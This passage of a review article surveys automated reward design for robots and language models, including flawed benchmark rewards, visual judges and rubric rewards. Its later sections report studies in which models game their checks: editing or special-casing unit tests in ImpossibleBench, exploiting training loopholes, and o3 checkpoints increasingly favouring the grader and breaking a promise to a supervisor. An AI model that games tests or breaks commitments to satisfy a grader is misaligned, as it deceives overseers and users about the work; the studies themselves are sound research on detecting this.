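The rewards in this experiment also contained errors that a careful reader could have found. A term labelled as a reward for alternating leg movements rewards any difference between the positions of two joints, even if the difference never changes. Based on the layout of the observation code, these are the first two joints in the list, which are probably in the waist. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses the forces at the same two joints instead of contact with the ground. These terms stayed in the later versions because the person commented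 on the agent's movement, not the code. Finding such errors requires checking what each variable contains rather than relying on the labels.

### Letting language models write the metric

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka automates the revision of rewards but depends on a person to supply F, the measure of good performance, which can be difficult for a new task. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and its surroundings and a sentence stating the objective. It generates and trains eight candidate rewards per round, much as Eureka does, but it also writes its own outer objective.

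In LEARN-Opt, one language model reasons about what a successful agent would do and proposes something to measure. Another turns the proposal into a program that scores recorded behaviour, and writes a second program that ranks the candidates by their scores. LEARN-Opt repeats this to get three independent analysers. For an ant that should run forward, one might measure average speed, another total distance, and a third speed with a deduction for drifting sideways. LEARN-Opt then selects the candidate that most analysers rank highest. It creates the analysers in the first round and reuses them unchanged for the rest of the search.

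Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks, running each method ten times with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They then retrained agents on each final reward with random seeds that the search had not used. The table gives the average over the ten runs and the result of the best run:

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
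|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

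On average, both methods did worse than the simulator's original hand-written reward on all five tasks. The best of ten runs beat the original on four tasks for each method, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. Someone who runs either system once should therefore expect a worse reward than the original. These results are compatible with the 83% reported for Eureka, because Ma and colleagues used a larger model and twice as many candidates per round, and their main results also come from the best of several searches.

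The best-of-ten results are the main evidence for LEARN-Opt, but Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best run using a metric they had written by hand for each task. A user without such a metric would have ten rewards, most of them probably poor, and would need another way to choose. The analysers could vote again, but the experiments don't test how well that would work.

Cardenoso and Caarls also used their own hand-written metrics to decide how many analysers to use. Across 150 sets of trained candidates, they checked how often the vote picked the candidate that those metrics ranked first. Accuracy improved up to three analysers and then levelled off. Giving each analyser more metrics lowered accuracy, so they settled on three analysers with one metric each.

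The written descriptions also contain part of the outer objective. The one for the cabinet task includes a paragraph defining success and states that the drawer counts as open when its position is greater than 0.35, the same threshold used in the hand-written metric. A language model that reads this description doesn't have to work out what success means, because a person has already defined it. Eureka reads the simulator's observation code instead, and Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor results on this task to the gap between that code and the objective.

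Another version of LEARN-Opt uses the hand-written metrics in place of its own. This should make little difference if the task description already contains the metric, and on the cabinet task the average rose only from 0.15 to 0.16. For the ant, whose description has no such definition of success, the average rose from 5.30 to 7.01. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The model-written metrics were therefore usable, but clearly worse than the hand-written ones on some tasks.

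The hand-written metrics also have flaws. According to the description, the cabinet simulation resets when the drawer passes 0.39, but the metric counts every step with the drawer at 0.35 or beyond. An arm that pulls the drawer all the way open would apparently have to start again, while one that stops just short of 0.39 could score a success at every step.

### Judging by video

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a system that replaces the metric with judgments based on images. A vision-language model, which can take text as well as images, makes these judgments. Lee and colleagues object that Eureka and similar methods rely on coarse signals such as success rates. A success rate doesn't show whether an agent that reached the goal ignored the rest of the instruction.

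RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks. For a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, these might be grasping the cup, lifting it and setting it down. After training an agent on each candidate reward, RDA takes frames from a recording of the agent and has the model rate how well the agent did each subtask. RDA selects the candidate with the highest average rating. The model then describes what went wrong and revises both the reward code and the list of subtasks. Training can continue from the best agent so far instead of starting again.

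Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four tasks for a humanoid robot. Its agents followed the instructions substantially better than agents from other methods did, with comparable success rates. This supports the idea that success rates had left out something people wanted, and that a visual judge could account for some of it.

However, in the version of RDA in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the judge sees only 20 frames, spread evenly over each recording. For an attempt of 1,000 steps, that is one frame every 50 steps, so a collision that happens between frames might not appear in any of them. Some quantities, such as the force of a robot's touch, are hard to judge even from a complete video. Lee and colleagues list imperfect perception of fine visual detail among RDA's limitations, along with the burden of training an agent for every candidate reward.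 They also report that RDA struggles when the reward for an early subtask conflicts with the reward for a later one.

### Where the specification goes

Both systems still depend on a human specification. LEARN-Opt moves it into the description of the robot and the statement of the objective. RDA moves it into the instruction, and a model's interpretation of that instruction fills in the rest. This can still be an improvement, because the model supplies common sense that nobody had to write down. A person can easily write "pour the water into the bucket", and a judge that looks at the result may detect that the kettle never tilted, which the hand-written F for that task could not.

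When a model also derives the metric from the task description, one source of information about the task disappears. Eureka has both a description and a separately written metric, F, so F can correct a mistake in the description. Among the descriptions that Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4, the one for DoorCloseInward describes opening a closed door, and the one for DoorOpenInward describes closing an open door. GPT-4 might write rewards for the wrong movement, but F would give the resulting agents low scores if it measured the right one. If a model derives the metric from the same faulty description, the reward and the metric will probably contain the same mistake, and the agent will get a high score for doing the wrong thing.

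Majority voting can reject one odd metric, but it doesn't solve this problem, because LEARN-Opt's three analysers all read the same text and may misread it in the same way. The benchmark's version of RDA has a similar weakness, since Claude Opus 5 both writes the rewards and judges the agents.

The two systems differ in how easily a person can check the new outer objective. LEARN-Opt's metrics are short programs that stay fixed after the first round, so a designer can read them before trusting the result. RDA's judge gives a rating with no formula to inspect, so a designer can test it on sample videos but can't read its standard of success in advance. For a critic who worries about legibility, RDA is worse than Eureka, where both the training reward and F are code.

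People may use a hand-written metric to design a search that doesn't use one when it runs. The developers of the benchmark improved RDA by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. They compared the configurations using a hand-written success measure that none of them could access while running. They then made a second version that differed only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's hand-written reward or success check instead of the visual judge's rating. Over all 21 tasks, the version with the hand-written signal ranked first of the eight methods tested, and the version with the visual judge ranked second. A model's judgement can therefore guide a search well on these tasks, at least after people have tuned the search using the measure that the judgement is supposed to replace.

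Many newer systems still use a hand-written F directly. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides reward writing among three language-model roles, which explore new ideas, make cautious improvements and combine good rewards. It chooses between the results using the success rate or another metric supplied with the task, as Eureka does.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general approach to robots that move through crowds. To save training time, it first screens candidate rewards on recorded journeys. A simple rule ranks the journeys, putting success ahead of progress and progress ahead of collision, and a reward passes if it ranks them in a similar order. Somebody chose the target metrics and decided which ones the rule would use, although Zhao and colleagues write that no expert has to design the rule because it follows directly from those metrics.

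Zhao and colleagues name avoiding unnecessary discomfort as part of the task, but their screening rule doesn't include it, and their results suggest that this matters. In the test with randomised human behaviour, EvoNav's robot reached its goal in 93.2% of runs, compared with 89.4% for CrowdNav++, an existing method with a hand-written reward. It also collided less often. But it spent 7.7% of the time intruding on people's space, compared with 4.2% for CrowdNav++. The robots trained with Eureka and with another language-model method also intruded more than 7% of the time.

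## A 2026 test of whether the outer objective measured the task

Zhao and colleagues measured intrusions separately from the rule that screened their rewards, so they could see that their robot crowded people. Finding such a gap requires examining the behaviour separately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic published in October 2026, includes a small study that does this.

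The benchmark's main purpose is to compare search methods. Its developers used six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, and two of their own to generate rewards for simulated robots and other simple bodies. All but one method trained 40 policies per search, and all used the same learning algorithm on any given task. This comparison shows which method scores highest. Two of the developers also watched the robots to check whether a high score meant the intended behaviour.

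### How people's ratings compared with the scores

The two raters watched 257 clips from 22 tasks. Each clip showed one attempt by a trained policy. The raters read the task description and rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected), each on a five-point scale. The clips came in random order without the name of the method, but the raters knew the study's purpose.

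The developers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the clips in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The two raters' correlation was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 24 and 17 clips that both rated. The raters gave the same completion rating to 42% of the shared clips, though their ratings differed by only about half a point on average.

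The next comparison is between the completion ratings and the benchmark's score for the same attempt, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Suite | Type of task | Average score | Average rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Robot arm moves objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies move or balance | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | Robot arm cares for a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
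| HumanoidBench | Humanoid walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, people's ratings were more favorable than the score. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot. The raters were probably too generous, so the low correlation is poor evidence against the score. On HumanoidBench, robots earned high scores by staying upright and moving forward in ways that the raters did not accept as walking or crawling.

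Both figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and the HumanoidBench figure comes from only two tasks.

### High scores without walking or crawling

The reference reward is the reward that comes with a benchmark environment. Of the 67 humanoid policies in the study, 9 earned more than 75% of it, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. In the clips, the robots flail their limbs frantically. This result is weaker than it sounds, because almost every robot looked unnatural, whether it earned a high or low reward: 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible.

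The strange movement might also have come from the learning algorithm or from the rewards that the search had found. To test this, the developers wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earn about as much reference reward as the trained robots. Neither policy came from a reward search or training, so neither process can explain their scores. The fault is in the outer objective, F, which gives high scores to behaviour that its designers would reject, so more training or a better search would not correct it.

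The formulas in Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, help explain how this happens. The reward for walking at each step is a product of four terms:

$$R_{\text{walk}} = \text{height}\times\text{upright}\times e\times\text{speed}$$

Height is 1 when the head is high enough, and upright is 1 when the torso is vertical. Speed is 1 when the robot moves forward at 1 metre per second or faster. The term e rewards low effort but only varies between 0.8 and 1, so a robot that uses its motors as hard as it can loses at most 20% of the reward. None of the terms depends on how the legs move or which way the robot faces.

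A reader could have found most of this in the formula, but perhaps not the backward hop. The paper's main text defines forward as a fixed direction in the world, whereas its appendix defines it relative to the robot's body. Under the appendix's definition, a robot hopping backwards would earn little or nothing. Its high score suggests the code uses the fixed direction.

The reward for crawling through a tunnel is a weighted sum:

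$$R_{\text{crawl}} = \text{tunnel}\times\big(0.1\,e+0.25\,\text{low}+0.25\,\text{orientation}+0.4\,\text{speed}\big)$$

The low and orientation terms reward a crawling posture, and the tunnel term depends only on whether the robot has strayed sideways. A robot that holds the right posture without moving can therefore earn almost 0.6 per step, or almost 600 over a 1,000-step attempt. Success requires a total of 700, and the robot can make up the difference by rocking back and forth, because the speed term rewards forward motion but never goes below zero for backward motion. In principle, a robot that moved forward at full speed for half the steps and backward for the other half would earn about 800 and end up where it started.

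Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, had already found similar problems without training a policy. Their controller repeatedly simulates possible movements a short way ahead and picks the best. With HumanoidBench's own rewards, it moved unrealistically. In a box-pushing task, the robot threw itself into postures from which it couldn't recover, because the test ended as soon as the box arrived. In the walking task, it did fairly well during the two-second test, but its reward fell almost to zero when the test continued.

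Meser and colleagues then added terms for balance, posture, effort and the direction the robot faces. The robot moved more realistically and also scored higher on HumanoidBench's original reward. F can therefore rate natural movement very highly, but it also rates other ways of moving highly, so a search that relies on F only weakly favors natural movement.

### A scratch with three thousand newtons

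In an Assistax task, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) sets the target force at 3 newtons and the target speed at 0.1 metres per second. One policy from the reward searches earned at least 75% of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The reward at each step, apart from a cost for using the motors, is

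$$R = e^{-d^2/0.1} + 4\left(\frac{v}{v^*}e^{-v/v^*}\right)\left(\frac{f}{f^*}e^{-f/f^*}\right)$$

Here d is the distance from the tool to the itch, v is the tool's speed, f is the contact force, and the starred values are the targets. The second part counts only when the tool is close to the itch. Each bracket peaks at about 0.37 when the robot hits the target exactly, so perfect scratching adds 4 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.54. Holding the tool at the itch earns 1, so a robot that does this without ever scratching can collect about 65% of the maximum.

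Too much force reduces the second part to zero but never below. At 30 newtons the force bracket is only 0.0005, so pressing a hundred times harder barely reduces the second part any further. One such step in an attempt of 1,000 steps reduces the total by less than a two-thousandth of its maximum.

Assistax also has an optional preference reward, which by default favours forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons. The policy scored poorly on it, which revealed a problem that the reference reward had missed. But the preference reward also falls towards zero without becoming negative, so it barely distinguishes 10 newtons from 3,000.

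Some of the force may be an artefact, since Assistax models the robot and the patient as rigid bodies, and a real arm would give way. The reward is still flawed, because it would treat a real force of this size the same way. The error is also hard to spot on video, which doesn't show force and often doesn't show the contact. Reading the formula is therefore a better check here than watching the agent, although watching was the better check for the false Oracle in NetHack.

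### Dense rewards and plain success measures

The rewards for walking, crawling and scratching are dense and hand-written, unlike the simple F that defenders of reward search recommend. On HumanoidBench and Assistax, the methods that selected rewards with a hand-written signal used these reference rewards as that signal. They therefore used one dense reward to search for another, as Pappalardo and colleagues did, and could inherit the first reward's mistakes.

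Meta-World is closer to what the defenders have in mind. It counts an attempt as successful if a success flag is set on at least one step. People's ratings agreed best with the score on this suite. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, though, because it is also much easier to see whether a drawer is open than whether a robot is walking at the right speed. The flag is imperfect too, because an attempt still counts as a success if the object reaches its target and then gets knocked away.

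HumanoidBench allows a more direct comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* replaces the reference reward in its main rankings with average forward speed as a share of 1 metre per second. For crawling, it multiplies this by the share of time spent in the tunnel. The rocking robot should score close to zero because its forward and backward movements cancel out. The robot that hops backwards would still score well because it covers the distance. The simpler measure removes the credit for posture that let rocking score well, but it still doesn't measure how the robot moves.

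*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (Hansen et al., 2024) also found this problem, using a simple objective and having more people judge the results. The objective rewarded simulated humanoids in proportion to their forward speed. The study compared an existing learning method with a new one that had first learned from recordings of human movement. The two earned similar rewards on most tasks, but when 46 students compared pairs of clips, 96% of their answers rated the new method's movement as more natural and 4% rated the two as equal. On the stairs, the existing method earned more reward than the new one, but its humanoid rolled up the steps instead of walking.

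This was a training reward, not the F of a reward search, but a search with forward speed as its F would also have favored the rolling robot. A short objective can still leave out something that matters to the designer.

### Judging from video

RDA and similar systems replace the hand-written F with a vision-language model that watches the robot. The developers expect that if people can't judge contact or speed from a video, these models will struggle too. The developers recommend giving the model the missing measurements, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed.

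The paper's own judge, Claude Opus 5, was least reliable on the best policies. On clips with low benchmark scores, its completion ratings were about as close to the score as people's were. On clips with high scores, the average gap between its ratings and the score almost doubled to about 0.42, while people's stayed near 0.23. Part of the gap may come from flaws in the benchmark, since a judge is right to mark down a flailing humanoid that the benchmark scores highly. Still, people watching the same kinds of clips disagreed with the score much less. Accurate ratings matter most for the best policies, because a search has to choose between them.

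A larger test supports the worry about contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and had 13 models judge whether each had succeeded. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and more reasoning didn't help.

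Specialised training can help, at least on familiar robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge that reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by one model of robot. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, the judge ranked a success above a failure about 89% of the time, slightly below the 90% it reached before the extra training.

Even a judge that looks accurate can mislead an agent that trains on its ratings. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, giving full marks to failed attempts. In a parts-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the judge's reward rose throughout training although the agent never completed the task. A designer could catch that failure by checking the success rate, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that this check can miss.

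They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using either a visual reward model called Robometer or the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The changes after training, in percentage points, were:

| Training reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
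|---|---|---|
| Visual reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The visual model scored a success above a failure 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time, little better than chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most of the untrained robot's failures achieved nothing and scored low, which raised the overall figure. Training shifts a policy towards whatever scores better than its usual attempts. Opening either drawer scored better, so the robot learned to do both more often. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with the visual model, but only to 10.0% with the completion signal.

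This is good evidence for a simple objective when the designer can measure success directly. Luo and colleagues also found that they could remove almost all of the visual model's extra wrong-drawer failures by editing the video so that objects not named in the instruction stayed where they started. But the designer has to know that wrong objects are the problem before choosing this repair.

The evidence for RDA itself depends partly on a model's judgments of videos. The finding that RDA's agents followed instructions better is based on ratings by GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy four times. To reduce bias, the researchers chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards. This doesn't rule out mistakes that both models make, such as missing a contact that the camera doesn't show.

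People caught some of these problems in the benchmark. The visual judge had been rating clips in which the camera hid the outcome, until the developers watched the clips and re-rendered them. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, which a judge working from the same descriptions can't correct. They therefore warn against relying on a model's judgements as the only check on an automated search.

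Designers may not be able to identify which ratings to review by asking raters how sure they are. People's high-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark score, but their low-confidence ratings were no further from it than their medium-confidence ones. With so few ratings, these differences are too small to be conclusive.

### Whether stronger search will widen the gap

The developers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They reason that task descriptions usually state what to achieve but omit much of how to do it, while language models that design rewards optimize aggressively for the score. The NetHack agent, which explored better than its predecessors, is an example of this danger.

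Their own ratings do not yet show this trend. The average gap between people's completion ratings and the benchmark score was about the same for low, medium and high scores. Naturalness also generally rose with the score (correlation 0.47). People rated 75 clips as largely or fully complete, but rated 11 of those very unnatural. These figures can't refute the prediction, because they compare policies of different quality, not searches of different strength. HumanoidBench can't test it either, because almost every naturalness rating there is already at the bottom of the scale.

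The effect of a stronger search probably depends on which behaviour scores highest. It could find a steady, natural walk and narrow the gap if that walk earns the most in the long run, as the results of Meser and colleagues suggest it might. But if rolling up the stairs earns more than walking, a stronger search will find rolling sooner than a weaker one would.

Only two people rated the robots, both from the research team, so their ratings can't establish how natural most people would find these robots. All the tasks are also simulated robotics or simple movement problems. These limits matter less for the findings about the scripted policies and the 3,000 newtons, because a single robot that gets a high crawling score by rocking in place is enough to show that the score doesn't measure crawling.

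It is harder to add naturalness to F than to notice that it is missing. The raters agreed only moderately on naturalness, and some unnatural movement may be harmless. Adding terms for gait, facing direction and force instead would turn F into another hand-weighted dense reward.

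## Language models trained against checkable outcomes

In mathematics and programming, the outer objective can be as simple as defenders of reward search want. A short program can check whether a final answer matches the known one. It can also run a piece of code through unit tests, which compare the code's output with expected values. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of such a check as the reward for a language model. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to how far its reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

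$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

In RLVR, the check is both the outer objective and the training reward. There is only one level, so RLVR by itself is not reward search. This makes it a useful test of the defenders' case, because there are no shaping terms that could have caused a failure.

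### Rubrics tuned to an outcome

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a framework that trains models on a checklist, called a rubric, with another language model as the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here x is the request, y is the answer, c_k is one criterion, s is the judge's score on that criterion and w_k is the criterion's weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights and pass-or-fail scores, so an answer that meets three of four criteria earns 0.75. A rubric reward is a weighted sum, like a hand-written dense reward, but it is given once per answer rather than at every step. Anyone can read the criteria, but the judge that applies them is a neural network.

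Most rubric training also has one level. *Rubrics as Rewards* leaves learning the weights to future work. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) includes a rubric baseline in which GPT-5 writes criteria from each question and its reference answer, and GPT-4o scores responses from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The baseline adds new criteria during training to distinguish between the model's current answers. This changes the reward, but the baseline doesn't use a separate outcome measure to judge which criteria were good.

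*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) does add a second level. Its system, ReVeR, trains the language model that writes the rubrics. The writer first learns to imitate a teacher model's rubrics. It then practises on HelpSteer2, a public collection of answers that people rated, using pairs in which one answer is preferred to the other. The writer produces a rubric for the request, a fixed judge scores both answers with it, and the writer earns

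$$r_G = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[S^+ > S^-]$$

S⁺ is the preferred answer's score and S⁻ is the other answer's score. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Suppose the request is to explain vaccines to a ten-year-old, and the preferred answer meets three of the rubric's four criteria while the other meets two. The rubric ranks them correctly, so the writer earns 1. If both answers meet three, the writer earns 0.

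The outer measure here is a record of human judgements, which nobody had to turn into a formula. The rubric writer sees only the request, so it can't simply describe the preferred answer, but it can still learn the raters' habits. If they tended to prefer long answers, for example, rubrics that ask for more detail would get more reward, even for requests that call for a short reply. The paper acknowledges that telling two given answers apart is a different target from being faithful to the task, and measures both. A person can read each rubric and see whether it asks for the right things, but can't check the network that will write the next one in the same way.

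*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) keeps the learned part entirely in text. It generates criteria from pairs with a recorded preference, and an independent verifier checks whether the criteria reproduce that preference. The system revises or discards those that fail, then gives the judge a selected set to use as a training reward. The designer can read the whole set before training starts. The paper calls the verifier only a weak safeguard against a model reinforcing its own errors.

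*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed and trains the judge to apply it. Several frontier models score each sample answer, and the median of their scores on each criterion becomes the target, so scores of 1, 1 and 0 give a target of 1. The judge is rewarded for matching these targets and for giving its verdict in the required format. It is used to train another model only after this training. Like LEARN-Opt's majority vote, the median doesn't remove a mistake that most of the models share. A reader can compare the judge's verdicts with the rubric, but the judge's written reasoning may not explain them, because the training doesn't check that reasoning.

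In all three systems, the outcome measure scores the reward itself, using existing answers. In the optimal reward problem, F instead scores an agent trained on the reward. Scoring the reward directly takes much less computation because it needs no training run for each candidate, but it doesn't show what a model would learn to do to satisfy the reward. A criterion that requires sources might correctly separate two stored answers, but a model trained on it might invent sources. The survey describes reward hacking as overfitting to brittle rubrics, which resembles how the visual reward model led a robot to open the wrong drawer. The table-question system of Agarwal and colleagues is closer to true reward search, since it tested the updated agent on held-out questions.

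### Passing tests without doing the task

A unit test doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but a model can pass it without doing the task as described. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often language models do this. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require the function to report that 7 is not prime. The model is instructed to follow the description and to stop if the tests are wrong. Any solution that passes must therefore violate the description, so the cheating rate is the share of solutions that pass.

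The two kinds of alteration are one-off, which changes one expected value, and conflicting, which adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The harder set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which the model repairs real software with many files. The easier set has 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%), where it had no tools and could only submit code. On SWE-bench it could edit files, including the tests. Some models changed the tests despite being explicitly told not to. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result, or that interfered with how the test compared values. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

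Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was more common on the impossible versions of easy tasks, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause. Zhong and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be harder to find in complicated programs.

These rates overstate how often the same models would cheat in ordinary work, where tests rarely contradict the task. Some passes may also be honest misreadings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it followed a faulty test to keep the software compatible with older code. But models also cheated on the unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues reviewed some of the solutions to those tasks that an automated monitor had flagged, and most were real cheating attempts.

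The rule "all tests pass" is easy to understand, but like the NetHack check, it is weak because of what it depends on. The agent may be able to change the files the check uses, or the tests may cover too few cases to catch code written only to pass them.

*ImpossibleBench* measures models after training, while *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) examines training itself. It uses four games, each with a loophole such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A strong optimiser can therefore find flaws in simple checks as well as complicated ones.

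### How well repairs work

Defenders of simple objectives can reply that these flaws are unusually easy to repair, and *ImpossibleBench* gives them considerable support. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on SWE-bench fell almost to zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code written to handle unexpected tests. But models also solved fewer of the original tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code aimed at particular tests.

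Other changes left the tests alone and altered the instructions or the choices open to the model:

| Change | Tasks (conflicting tests) | Model | Cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
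| Option to report a faulty task and stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The option to stop helped the OpenAI models far more than it helped Claude Opus 4.1. Under the strictest instructions, o3 still had a cheating rate of 33% on LiveCodeBench, so a fix that works for one model may not be enough for another.

A designer can also test a check before training anything on it. Zhong and colleagues ran their altered SWE-bench tests on the original correct solution and on an empty one that changed nothing, both of which should have failed. At least one passed in 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and they removed those tasks. For ordinary tests, a designer can check that a known correct solution passes and an empty one fails. This takes minutes and gives a definite answer. No such quick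 test could have shown how large the thirst penalty should be in the Hungry-Thirsty world.

Finding the flaw is harder. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of the work and flag cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the changes were more complex and some came with plausible excuses. A designer who relied on these monitors would miss many of the cases that show where a test needs repair. Adding a few impossible tasks to an evaluation is a more reliable way to detect that a model cheats, because any pass on them is evidence of cheating, but it will not reveal every weak test among the ordinary tasks.

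These repairs removed opportunities to cheat or made the instructions clearer, but none of them retrained the models. A model that still tended to prioritize passing the tests could therefore do so again wherever someone left the tests exposed.

### What a model learns from its grader

Even when the check is correct, a model can learn the wrong aim, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose one model tries to do what users want and another tries to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both models give the same answers, so no outer objective based on those answers can distinguish them.

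Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and they measured this by changing the belief:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as mock news articles and company memos, about a harmless choice of coding style. In one set, the grader rewards double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
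2. They trained one copy of the same model on each set.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

If the copies follow the grader, the first will use double quotation marks more often than the second. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users wanted the same thing and follow it for their sake.

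The measure is the gap in log-odds between the two copies, where R is the rate at which a copy uses the style:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

This scale makes changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes in the middle. Before applying the method to OpenAI's models, the researchers tested it on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the extra training may not have been strong enough to reverse it.

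They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models OpenAI released. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other three against each other. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Because the method may be biased towards the grader, this trend is stronger evidence than the size of the gap at any one checkpoint.

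A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and breaking the promise allows it to finish the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise, with the log-odds gap worked out from those shares:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
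|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

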